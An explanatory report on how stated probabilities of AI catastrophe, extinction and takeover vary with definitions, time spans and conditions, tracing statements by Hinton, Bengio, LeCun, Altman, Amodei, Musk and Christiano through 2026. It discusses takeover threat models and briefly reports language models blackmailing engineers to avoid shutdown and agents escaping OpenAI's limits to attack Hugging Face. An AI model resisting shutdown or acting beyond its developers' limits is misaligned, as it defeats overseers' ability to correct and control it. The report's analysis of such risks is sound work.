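# How stated positions on AI risk change over time, and how catastrophe differs from extinction

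## What counts as catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

The debate over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could harm whole societies or the entire human species. Researchers, company heads and politicians have argued about it in public for more than a decade, often by quoting a single percentage, anywhere from under 1% to over 90%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. One speaker gives the chance that many people die, another the chance that everyone dies, and another the chance that people survive but lose control of their future. Similarly, when one person's estimate changes over the years, they may have changed their mind or may only be answering a different question.

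### One person, several numbers

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, published a set of best guesses about AI risk. He estimated a 22% probability of an AI takeover, a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. By powerful AI he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The three figures are consistent because they describe different outcomes, but they would contradict one another if each were read as the probability of disaster.

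The 22% for takeover consists of 15 points for AI systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those systems build later. The 20% for mass death consists of 11 points in which a takeover kills people and 9 in which something else does, such as a more destructive war or terrorism during a period of very fast change. Christiano's 46% is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for other mass death, and 15 for futures ruined in some other way, such as by a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo. Subtracting the 20 points in which most people die leaves 26, so in more than half of the futures that Christiano counted as ruined, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

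He wrote this down because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast, but the misreading continued. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) as 50%. His closest figure is 11% for most humans dying through a takeover, which is still not extinction, since by "most" he meant more than half. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, on the reference site AISafety.info, gives his estimate for extinction as 20% and includes the actual wording, "most humans die", only in a footnote.

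Christiano wrote that his own guesses drift from day to day, perhaps from 50% to 66% to 33% on three consecutive days, usually without any new evidence. Someone's stated figure may therefore change by ten or fifteen points even though they haven't changed their mind and are answering the same question.

### The terms and how they overlap

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasting studies set the threshold at more than 10% of the people alive, within five years, though some AI laws use "catastrophic" for far fewer deaths. Human extinction is the death of every human being, or in some studies of all but a few thousand. A catastrophe can therefore fall far short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees,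 so a process that wrecks the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to reach all the survivors.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, seize effectively all power from humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual argument for expecting one, which is that such systems may prefer a world they fully control and so may disempower the people trying to control them. By this definition, a takeover need not kill anyone. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives three reasons to regard a takeover as a catastrophe: humanity loses control over its future, or people lose the capacity to lead flourishing lives, or people go extinct. Christiano thought a takeover would be bad in expectation but allowed that the result might not be "an objectively terrible future".

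Permanent disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, with or without mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki set two tests for it. People must have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, and they must have no realistic way to regain it. Handing a task to a machine meets neither test. Permanent disempowerment could come through a takeover, or gradually, as people and institutions delegate one decision after another for sensible reasons, until the bodies with formal authority to reverse the arrangement can no longer do so.

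Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the terms, covering extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the standard definition, in which intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out prematurely or survives but permanently loses a large part of its "potential for desirable future development". Bostrom sorts the cases into four classes. Humanity may die out early; survive but never reach full technological maturity, for instance after a collapse from which it does not recover; reach maturity in an irremediably flawed form; or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects later. People survive, at least for a time, in the last three. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples of survivable cases, including a totalitarian regime that uses advanced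 technology to control the whole world permanently, and a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning.

The table applies these definitions to six imagined outcomes.

| Outcome | Global catastrophe | Human extinction | AI takeover | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic made with AI help kills a third of humanity; the survivors rebuild | yes | no | no | no | no |
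| The same pandemic, but advanced civilisation never returns | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| An AI-driven war kills everyone; no AI system ends up in charge | yes | yes | no | only in that nobody is left | yes |
| Misaligned AI seizes power and kills everyone | yes | yes | yes | only in that nobody is left | yes |
| Misaligned AI rules for good; nearly everyone lives | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| People hand over control step by step and cannot take it back; nobody dies | no | no | no | yes | yes, if the loss is great enough |

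The outcome in the table where humans survive under permanent AI rule causes most of the confusion in public argument. It is an existential catastrophe even though it need not involve any deaths, and many researchers who quote a high risk partly have it in mind.

Extinction is normally a global catastrophe, but a species that dwindled over centuries through low birth rates would go extinct without any five-year period of mass death. Extinction also does not always count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe in terms of intelligent life that comes from Earth, whatever its species, and Greaves argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient. On that reasoning, AI could in principle end the human species without causing an existential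 catastrophe.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes keeping the word "existential" mainly for extinction, because writers on AI use different terms interchangeably. One of its examples is a 2023 article by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Ordinary readers also understand "existential" in this narrower sense. But the change would leave no term for permanent AI rule over living people, and it would cut Christiano's "existential" figure from 46% to below 20% without any change in his views. This report uses the wide sense, which is older.

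P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI ends in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes, generally including extinction, permanent disempowerment or civilisational collapse, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. The news site Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), found that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include collapse or loss of control. The term conveys someone's general level of worry, but it is nearly useless for comparing different people, or the same person in different years, unless the speakers say which outcomes they include.

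### Outcome, time span, condition and cause

A probability estimate of AI risk needs to specify the outcome, the period, the assumptions and the cause. Changing any of these can change a person's estimate even if their beliefs stay the same.

People who use "doom" for different outcomes can misread each other's estimates. A reader's comment under Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, two imaginary people who both think AI will very likely disempower humanity, though neither much expects it to kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives her p(doom) as 90%. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely but considers it an acceptable trade-off, and he answers 5% because he takes "doom" to mean everyone's death. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob sees little danger of losing control. *Taboo p(doom)* describes the opposite case, in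 which two people give the same number but would probably want different things done, because one expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and life may be very good.

The time span matters because small yearly risks accumulate. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction each year, given survival up to then. That same belief implies a risk of about 5% over ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰) and about 31% over 75 years, and the risk approaches certainty as the time span grows without limit. King's essay lists deaths "within 5-10 years" and deaths within 80 to 200 years among the many things people mean by p(doom), and reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills us.

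Conditions are harder to spot because speakers often leave them unsaid. Christiano gave a 15% chance of takeover by systems that humans build, taking into account the efforts people will make to prevent it. Asked about a world in which nobody makes such efforts, he said 50%. Even careful people lose track of these conditions. In the same exchange, a reader put the chance of disaster above 95% if AI governance fails, and Christiano took the gap from his own 50% as a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the 95% was conditional on governments and firms making efforts that prove insufficient, rather than making none. That condition comes close to assuming the disaster.

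The most common condition is that somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that this happens this century, a 60% chance of extinction if it does, and no risk from AI otherwise. Their overall figure is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If a few years of rapid progress persuade them that superintelligence is almost certain to arrive, that figure rises towards 60%, even though they think superintelligence is no more dangerous than before. For this reason *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post prompted by the objections of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends at least separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon", under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure may be too high, and that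 others will quote it as a forecast anyway. That seems right, but it is a reason to state the condition each time rather than to drop the distinction.

Axios describes two broad paths to disaster, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A speaker who counts only loss of control will give a lower number than one who counts both. Christiano puts the chance that most humans die at 11% if a takeover has to be the cause, and at 20% if war and terrorism in the same period also count. He would not describe some of the additional deaths as "from AI", though he doubted that the distinction would comfort most people.

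Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different conditions, periods or endpoints cannot simply be combined. They also give a formula for adding up the parts when the definitions do match:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is an existential catastrophe, C is a civilisation-scale disaster caused through AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome after that disaster. If C stands for the death of most humans, Christiano's figures give P(C) = 20% and P(E without C) = 26%. His total of 46% for P(E) then requires Q to be zero, meaning that no world in which most people die ever recovers. When a reader queried the wording, Christiano conceded that he had been imprecise and had treated the death of most humans by war or terrorism as about as likely as extinction. If he had assumed that survivors recover in a third of those cases, their contribution to the total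 would fall from 9 points to 6, and the total would be 43%. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in such guesses, but for some people, whether survivors can recover is the most important fact about any disaster.

### Why the line between catastrophe and extinction matters

The best-known statement of the view that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which predates the AI debate by decades. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he supposed most people would think the opposite. He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years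 old, so nearly all of human history may still lie ahead and would be lost if everyone died.

He thought two groups that otherwise share little would agree. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would mourn the happy lives that would never be lived. People who care little about total happiness but a great deal about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world would mourn the loss of future achievements.

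Bostrom estimates that extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives, assuming that a population of a billion people with ordinary lifespans could continue on Earth for a billion years. That is more than a million times the roughly eight billion people alive now. Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, quotes an estimate of the same order, that a war killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one killing 99% of people. On these estimates, even tiny reductions in extinction risk are enormously valuable, a conclusion Bostrom embraces.

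The comparison depends on a moral assumption and on the empirical assumption that the surviving 1% rebuild. If they stay at subsistence level permanently, as in Greaves's example, the 99% war also destroys most of the future, and the gap between the two wars is much smaller. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually recover even from a complete collapse, and asks anyone who predicts otherwise to explain what would prevent it.

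The moral assumption is more contested. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse mainly when it is worse for somebody who exists, or who will exist whatever we do. The strongest versions hold that trillions of additional happy lives would not make the world better, while weaker versions give such lives some weight, but less. If only the deaths of living people count, Parfit's ordering reverses. With eight billion people alive, going from peace to the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion people, and going from there to extinction kills about 80 million more, so the first loss is 99 times as large. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on such views, and that there are other reasons to doubt that the loss would be enormous, such as giving strong priority to reducing suffering or counting the harm humans do to other species. Philosophers have not settled the central question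 of whether a person who never comes to exist has lost anything, or whether the world has lost something on their behalf.

The two moral views group AI outcomes differently. Someone who follows Parfit and Bostrom will tend to place extinction and permanent AI rule over survivors close together, since either may prevent humanity from achieving most of what it could have; Bostrom calls the survivable classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. Someone who compares death tolls will see eight billion deaths from extinction and perhaps none under AI rule. Christiano thought it mattered whether the chance that literally everyone dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but it made little difference to his own priorities. The only one of his guesses that he connected with his day job was the 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build.

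## What prominent figures have said since 2014

Christiano wrote down his own definitions, which few people do. Most of the well-known estimates of AI risk come from interviews, where the interviewer often chooses the outcome to be estimated and rarely asks about the time span. Many of the figures that newspapers repeat come from six people. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI.

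### Hinton before and after Google

Hinton was pessimistic about AI long before the public knew him for it, but his fear in 2015 was a different one, that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He told Raffi Khatchadourian of the *New Yorker* that he expected this to happen. He thought machines more intelligent than humans were decades away. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, though he gave a baby controlling its mother as an exception.

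In early 2023, Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about how soon AI would become more intelligent than people. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether this would happen. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that he had come to regret his part in developing AI because he saw no easy way to keep "bad actors" from misusing it. He had a similar fear in 2015. Hinton said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google. But he was still working there when he said in a television interview that March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

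### One range, several outcomes

凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, dates Hinton's first number to 2023, when he gave about a 10% chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity. In June 2024, at a question session held by the AI testing organisation METR, he gave two figures for the existential threat. His own estimate was above 50%, but he preferred not to state it because other people he knew thought the threat was lower. Taking their opinions into account, he arrived at 10 to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence, prints only the "more than 50 percent", while most newspapers print only the 10 to 20%.

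That December, Hinton was asked on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance. "Not really, 10 to 20", he answered. The guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, said "you're going up", and Hinton replied, "If anything." The technology site Fudzilla described the old 10% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome and the new range as the chance of human extinction within three decades. Conley, at the news site Common Dreams, treated both figures as estimates of extinction and wrote that Hinton believed the chances were growing.

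Hinton had just said "Not really", so he probably had one general level of worry in mind and wasn't distinguishing between extinction and catastrophe. If Fudzilla's wording is right and he meant both figures literally, he had become much more pessimistic than he seems from the numbers. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so a 10 to 20% chance of extinction alone would imply a higher chance of catastrophe overall.

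His later interviews support this reading. In April 2025 he estimated a 10 to 20% risk that AI will eventually take control from humans, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. People might survive such a takeover. Fortune quoted him in the same interview calling his figure a "wild guess" and saying the probability was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". Three months later he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). If the yearly risk is constant, that is about 28% over 30 years, which is above the range he gave the BBC. Both figures can be right, because catastrophic harm covers more than extinction.

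Hinton changed one of his beliefs in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his proposal that developers give AI a "maternal instinct", since a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He had used the same example ten years earlier, but as an exception rather than a model for designing AI. On CNN (2026) that August he said the idea of AI that cares more about us than about itself had made him "a little less scared in the last year or so". He added that the big companies were making AI smarter without working on this. On the podcast One Decision he said he saw no chance of stopping AI development, and that the only hope was a superintelligent AI that "doesn't want to get rid of people".

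Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate stayed the same while he became less scared, so an unchanged number is weak evidence that someone's view hasn't changed. His public comments have become more specific. In September 2026, after he had briefed US senators, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported his explanation that AI can become dangerous without a bad actor, because it "may derive subgoals" that make it want people gone. In a podcast on 6 October, covered for Chinese readers in *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), he said that developers should have to prove a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must, and that only a year or two might remain to prepare.

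### Huang's criticism and Hinton's answer

Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton by name on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026, saying "All of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports Huang's argument that the 10% is "not grounded on science" and that such talk does harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. In the same month, he called it irresponsible to predict that AI could destroy humanity in a few years (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026), though Hinton's figure is for the coming decades.

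Huang was attacking an old estimate of extinction risk that had been presented to him as a recent estimate of the risk of societal collapse. In Scribner's account, Klein asked about Hinton's "recent estimate" of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, and the article links to the CNN interview of August. Hinton gave no number in that interview. The presenter, Phil Mattingly, read out an old quotation about a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity", and Hinton replied that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios also reported in September that Hinton had "more recently" given the range, citing the same interview.

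Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October. According to Constantin, he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. 凤凰网 also reports him saying that we don't know how serious the risk is, only that it is serious. The headline above this answer nevertheless puts his probability of AI driving humanity extinct at 10 to 20%.

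With his "gut feeling" remark to CNN, Hinton already conceded Huang's point that no research produced the figure. But the bus comparison still depends on the size of the risk, because people board buses that have a one-in-a-million chance of crashing. So Hinton is claiming, roughly, that the chance of disaster is too large to ignore, and he needs some reason to believe that.

Huang's criticism of Hinton's record is partly fair. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train and hire them. He made the opposite mistake about general intelligence, which by his own account he had expected much too late. He also told the *Guardian* that AI agents which go rogue and communicate among themselves had seemed like science fiction a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". He was referring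 to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. The attack shows that AI systems can act outside their developers' limits, but it is little help in judging whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

Huang and Hinton are closer on policy. Huang told Klein that laboratories that can't control their models shouldn't ship them, and he backed outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). This is close to Hinton's demand for proof of safety before release.

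### Bengio's turns

Bengio became alarmed at about the same time as Hinton. He wrote in 2023 that he had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought five to twenty years was more likely. That July he told Australia's ABC News that he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" (reprinted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*). He had been asking people for weeks to persuade him that he needn't worry, but nobody had managed to.

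The ABC also reported some of the reasoning behind his 20%. Bengio gave a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those figures multiply to more than 25%, so he must have made some further allowance to reach 20%. If he later became certain that human-level AI would arrive within the decade, the same reasoning would give about 40%. His 20% includes harm by people using AI as a weapon, and "catastrophic" doesn't have to mean that everyone dies.

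In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. That October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracy, would be unacceptable. On that view, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 5% or 20%. In January 2026 he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of LawZero's research.

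On the day of Hinton's *Guardian* interview, he, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists signed an open letter calling for a new international body. It would make rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures. Signing the letter is consistent with Bengio's optimism about LawZero, since he may think both that a safe design exists and that companies are failing to contain the systems they have already built. He also doesn't think present systems could take over. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, found that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control.

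### LeCun's scepticism

LeCun knows the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio do, but he considers their fear misplaced. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", and he argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto the same month.

Yann LeCun thinks that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, which AI did not. In an online exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that year, he wrote that people clever enough to build superintelligence would not be stupid enough to give it objectives without safeguards. He has also long held that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence, because they understand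 too little about the physical world and plan badly. On this view, the dangerous systems don't exist yet, and nobody can make them safe before knowing how they will work.

Hinton's point about subgoals answers the first of these. A system with no survival instinct may still work out that it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. In the July 2025 session, he argued against LeCun that language models already try to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, as they had in company tests. LeCun would have to answer that safeguards can prevent this, so his position depends heavily on whether developers build them. Hinton told CNN that the companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 had been "a bit sloppy" about containing them. LeCun could fairly reply that those were language-model agents, not the kind of system he recommends. Still, the incidents count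 against his assumption that capable engineers can be relied on to take precautions.

His estimate has stayed close to zero. News reports in April 2024 gave it as below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. Axios quoted him in September 2026 as saying that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nuclear war is far more likely than an asteroid that ends the species, so the newer comparison is a weaker claim. It is consistent with his earlier estimate and doesn't show that he has become more worried.

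LeCun's timeline and job have changed more. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and noted that Altman expected about the same. A year later he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build the kind of AI he thinks is needed. He can no longer rely much on human-level AI being far off as a reason for calm, so his case depends more on good design.

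### Altman from 2015 to 2026

In February 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He clearly meant extinction, because he contrasted this threat with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. He gave no numerical probability, and he was writing about a machine that nobody had yet built.

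In January 2023 Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". That May he testified before the US Senate, where Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's sentence from 2015 and suggested that he may have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that he had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a public statement that named the risk of extinction. It is very unlikely that his beliefs changed twice in two weeks. At the hearing he was answering a senator, whereas the public statement was a prepared sentence that he endorsed.

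His tone became calmer after that. In December 2024 he said human-level AI would arrive sooner than most people think and would matter much less. But at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 he listed three fears: that a hostile group gets superintelligence first and uses it, that AI resists human control, and that society comes to depend on AI decisions it can't understand. The third is a form of permanent disempowerment and does not appear in the 2015 post. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) that October, he gave no percentage but said it was big enough to take seriously. In September 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

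Between the first and last of these statements, Altman went from running a start-up investment firm to running a company that makes the technology he was describing. It isn't obvious how that affected what he said. An AI company has reason to reassure customers and regulators, but warning about its products also advertises how powerful they are. Huang has suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to win business for the cybersecurity industry, though he has interests of his own, since his company sells the chips used to train AI models.

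### Amodei and Musk

Amodei gave his best-known estimate on *The Logan Bartlett Show* in October 2023, when he put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. He included failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI provokes, and a society that can't cope. Many of these would leave most people alive. In 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the benefits of AI, but wrote there that most people still underestimate the risks as well as the benefits. In September 2025, at an Axios event, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". This is the top of his 2023 range applied to a vaguer outcome, so it doesn't show that his estimate rose.

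Axios lists Amodei's range of 10 to 25% next to Musk's and Hinton's figures as an answer to how likely doom is, though it keeps the words "catastrophic outcome". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Russell as saying that even the heads of the competing companies say the winner has a significant probability of causing human extinction. Altman's and Musk's words support that. Amodei signed the same statement on extinction risk as Altman, but his range is not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

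Musk was one of the first famous people to warn about AI. In October 2014 he said it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and four months later he announced xAI. A year after the letter he estimated the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20%, and said he probably agreed with Hinton. In April 2025 Hinton said he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk on 10 to 20%, though he meant the chance that AI takes over. Each man was referring to the other and they named different outcomes, so the matching ranges are not two independent estimates of the same risk.

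In February 2025, Musk said on Joe Rogan's podcast that there was "only" a 20% chance of annihilation. That July, at the launch of a new xAI model, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it happen. He hadn't lowered his estimate, but he seems to have decided that he would rather build the technology than stand aside.

### The figures side by side

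| Date | Speaker and occasion | Outcome named | Time span | Condition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | Musk, talk at MIT | existential threat | none | none | none |
| Feb 2015 | Altman, blog | end of humanity | none | superhuman AI exists | none |
| 2023 | Hinton | catastrophic consequences | none | none | about 10% |
| July 2023 | Bengio, ABC News | "turns out catastrophic" | human-level AI within a decade | none; timing is part of the estimate | about 20% |
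| Oct 2023 | Amodei, podcast | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | none | none | 10–25% |
| Mar 2024 | Musk, conference | end of humanity | none | none | 10–20% |
| Apr 2024 | LeCun, press reports | AI wiping us out | none | none | below 0.01% |
| June 2024 | Hinton, METR | existential threat | none | none | above 50%; 10–20% allowing for others' views |
| Dec 2024 | Hinton, BBC | extinction, as reported | 30 years | none | 10–20% |
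| Feb 2025 | Musk, podcast | annihilation | none | none | 20% |
| Apr 2025 | Hinton, CBS News | AI takes control | "eventually" | none | 10–20% |
| July 2025 | Hinton, public interview | catastrophic harm | 20 years | none | 20% |
| Sept 2025 | Amodei, Axios event | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | 25% |
| Oct 2025 | Altman, interview | p(doom), undefined | none | none | above zero |
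| Sept 2026 | LeCun, Axios | p(doom), undefined | none | none | "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust |
| Oct 2026 | Hinton, *Guardian* | humanity wiped out, as reported | coming decades | none | 10–20%, to convey seriousness |

Most entries for time span and condition are "none". Without a stated time span and condition, a reader can't tell whether Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% conflict, or whether either man has changed his mind since 2023.

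### Which changes are changes of belief

The best evidence that a speaker's belief has changed is that they announce the change and give a reason that has to do with AI itself. Hinton and Bengio both did this in 2023, when progress in language models persuaded them that human-level AI was much closer than they had thought. Both later said they had become more optimistic, Hinton because he thought developers could build AI that cares about people and Bengio because of LawZero's research. LeCun's shorter timeline is probably another example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is unusual in giving both an old and a new figure. He said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years before. Hinton and Bengio mainly changed their views on when powerful AI will arrive or whether a remedy exists, and neither announced a new view of how many people a disaster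 would kill.

Much of the apparent change in Hinton's numbers arises because they refer to different outcomes, and journalists and presenters introduced some of those differences. Lists of quotations also mix outcomes. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* defines p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes", then lists Bengio's 20% for a catastrophe and two of Christiano's figures. It also includes 20% from Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose interviewer had asked for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. That could happen in a disaster that most people survive.

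The clearest example of a change in time span or condition is hypothetical. Bengio partly explained how he got his 20%, and his explanation implies that the figure would double if he became certain about the timing and changed nothing else. A footnote in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* raises another condition, how people respond to the danger. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think nobody can prevent the disaster, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If governments unexpectedly took strong action, only the second person would have reason to lower their estimate.

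A speaker's audience and job are the hardest explanations to prove for changes in stated positions, though they are the most tempting. Altman's testimony is a good example of an audience affecting an answer. Hinton has been open about considering his listeners. According to 凤凰网, when the *Guardian* interview turned to whether AI deserves moral concern, he said that people stop listening once you claim to have moral obligations to these alien beings, and that he was willing to be selfish and side with humans. Hinton's warnings became more frequent after he left a large company, while Altman and Musk kept warning after founding theirs. Six careers are too few to establish a pattern, and people choose their jobs partly because of what they believe.

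### What a record of quotations leaves out

Journalists select statements that make good headlines, and an extinction percentage makes a better headline than a call for safety tests. 新浪网, another Chinese portal, covered a further *Guardian* interview with Hinton on 3 November in *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), under a headline about AI tearing society apart. Hinton has worried about both extinction and social breakdown for years, but a reader who had seen only the headlines from October and November might think he had moved from the first to the second within three weeks.

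The wording of a question also affects the answer. Mattingly introduced the phrase "wipe out humanity", Javid introduced "you're going up", and Blumenthal brought up jobs. Guests on live radio or television usually accept a question's terms and move on, so they don't necessarily agree with a definition they leave unchallenged. Editing and translation then change the wording further. The English version of Hinton's comparison has a bus crashing, while the Chinese version has a vehicle with a 10% chance of overturning. That difference is harmless, but editing and translation can also turn "catastrophic" into "extinct".

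Even an accurate and complete transcript records only what someone was willing to say. Hinton disclosed in 2024 that his estimate was more than twice the figure he preferred to give in public, and the others may have private estimates they have never mentioned. There are also long gaps between statements, and a person who says nothing about extinction for two years may have stopped worrying about it or may not have been asked.

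## The warnings from laboratory staff in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. In another of the posts, reprinted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

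Evan Hubinger answered 83 minutes later, going by the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

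Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, wrote in a personal capacity the same night that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. He thought they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise develop it first.

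The next day Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He wrote in a statement that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and "then most people could die".

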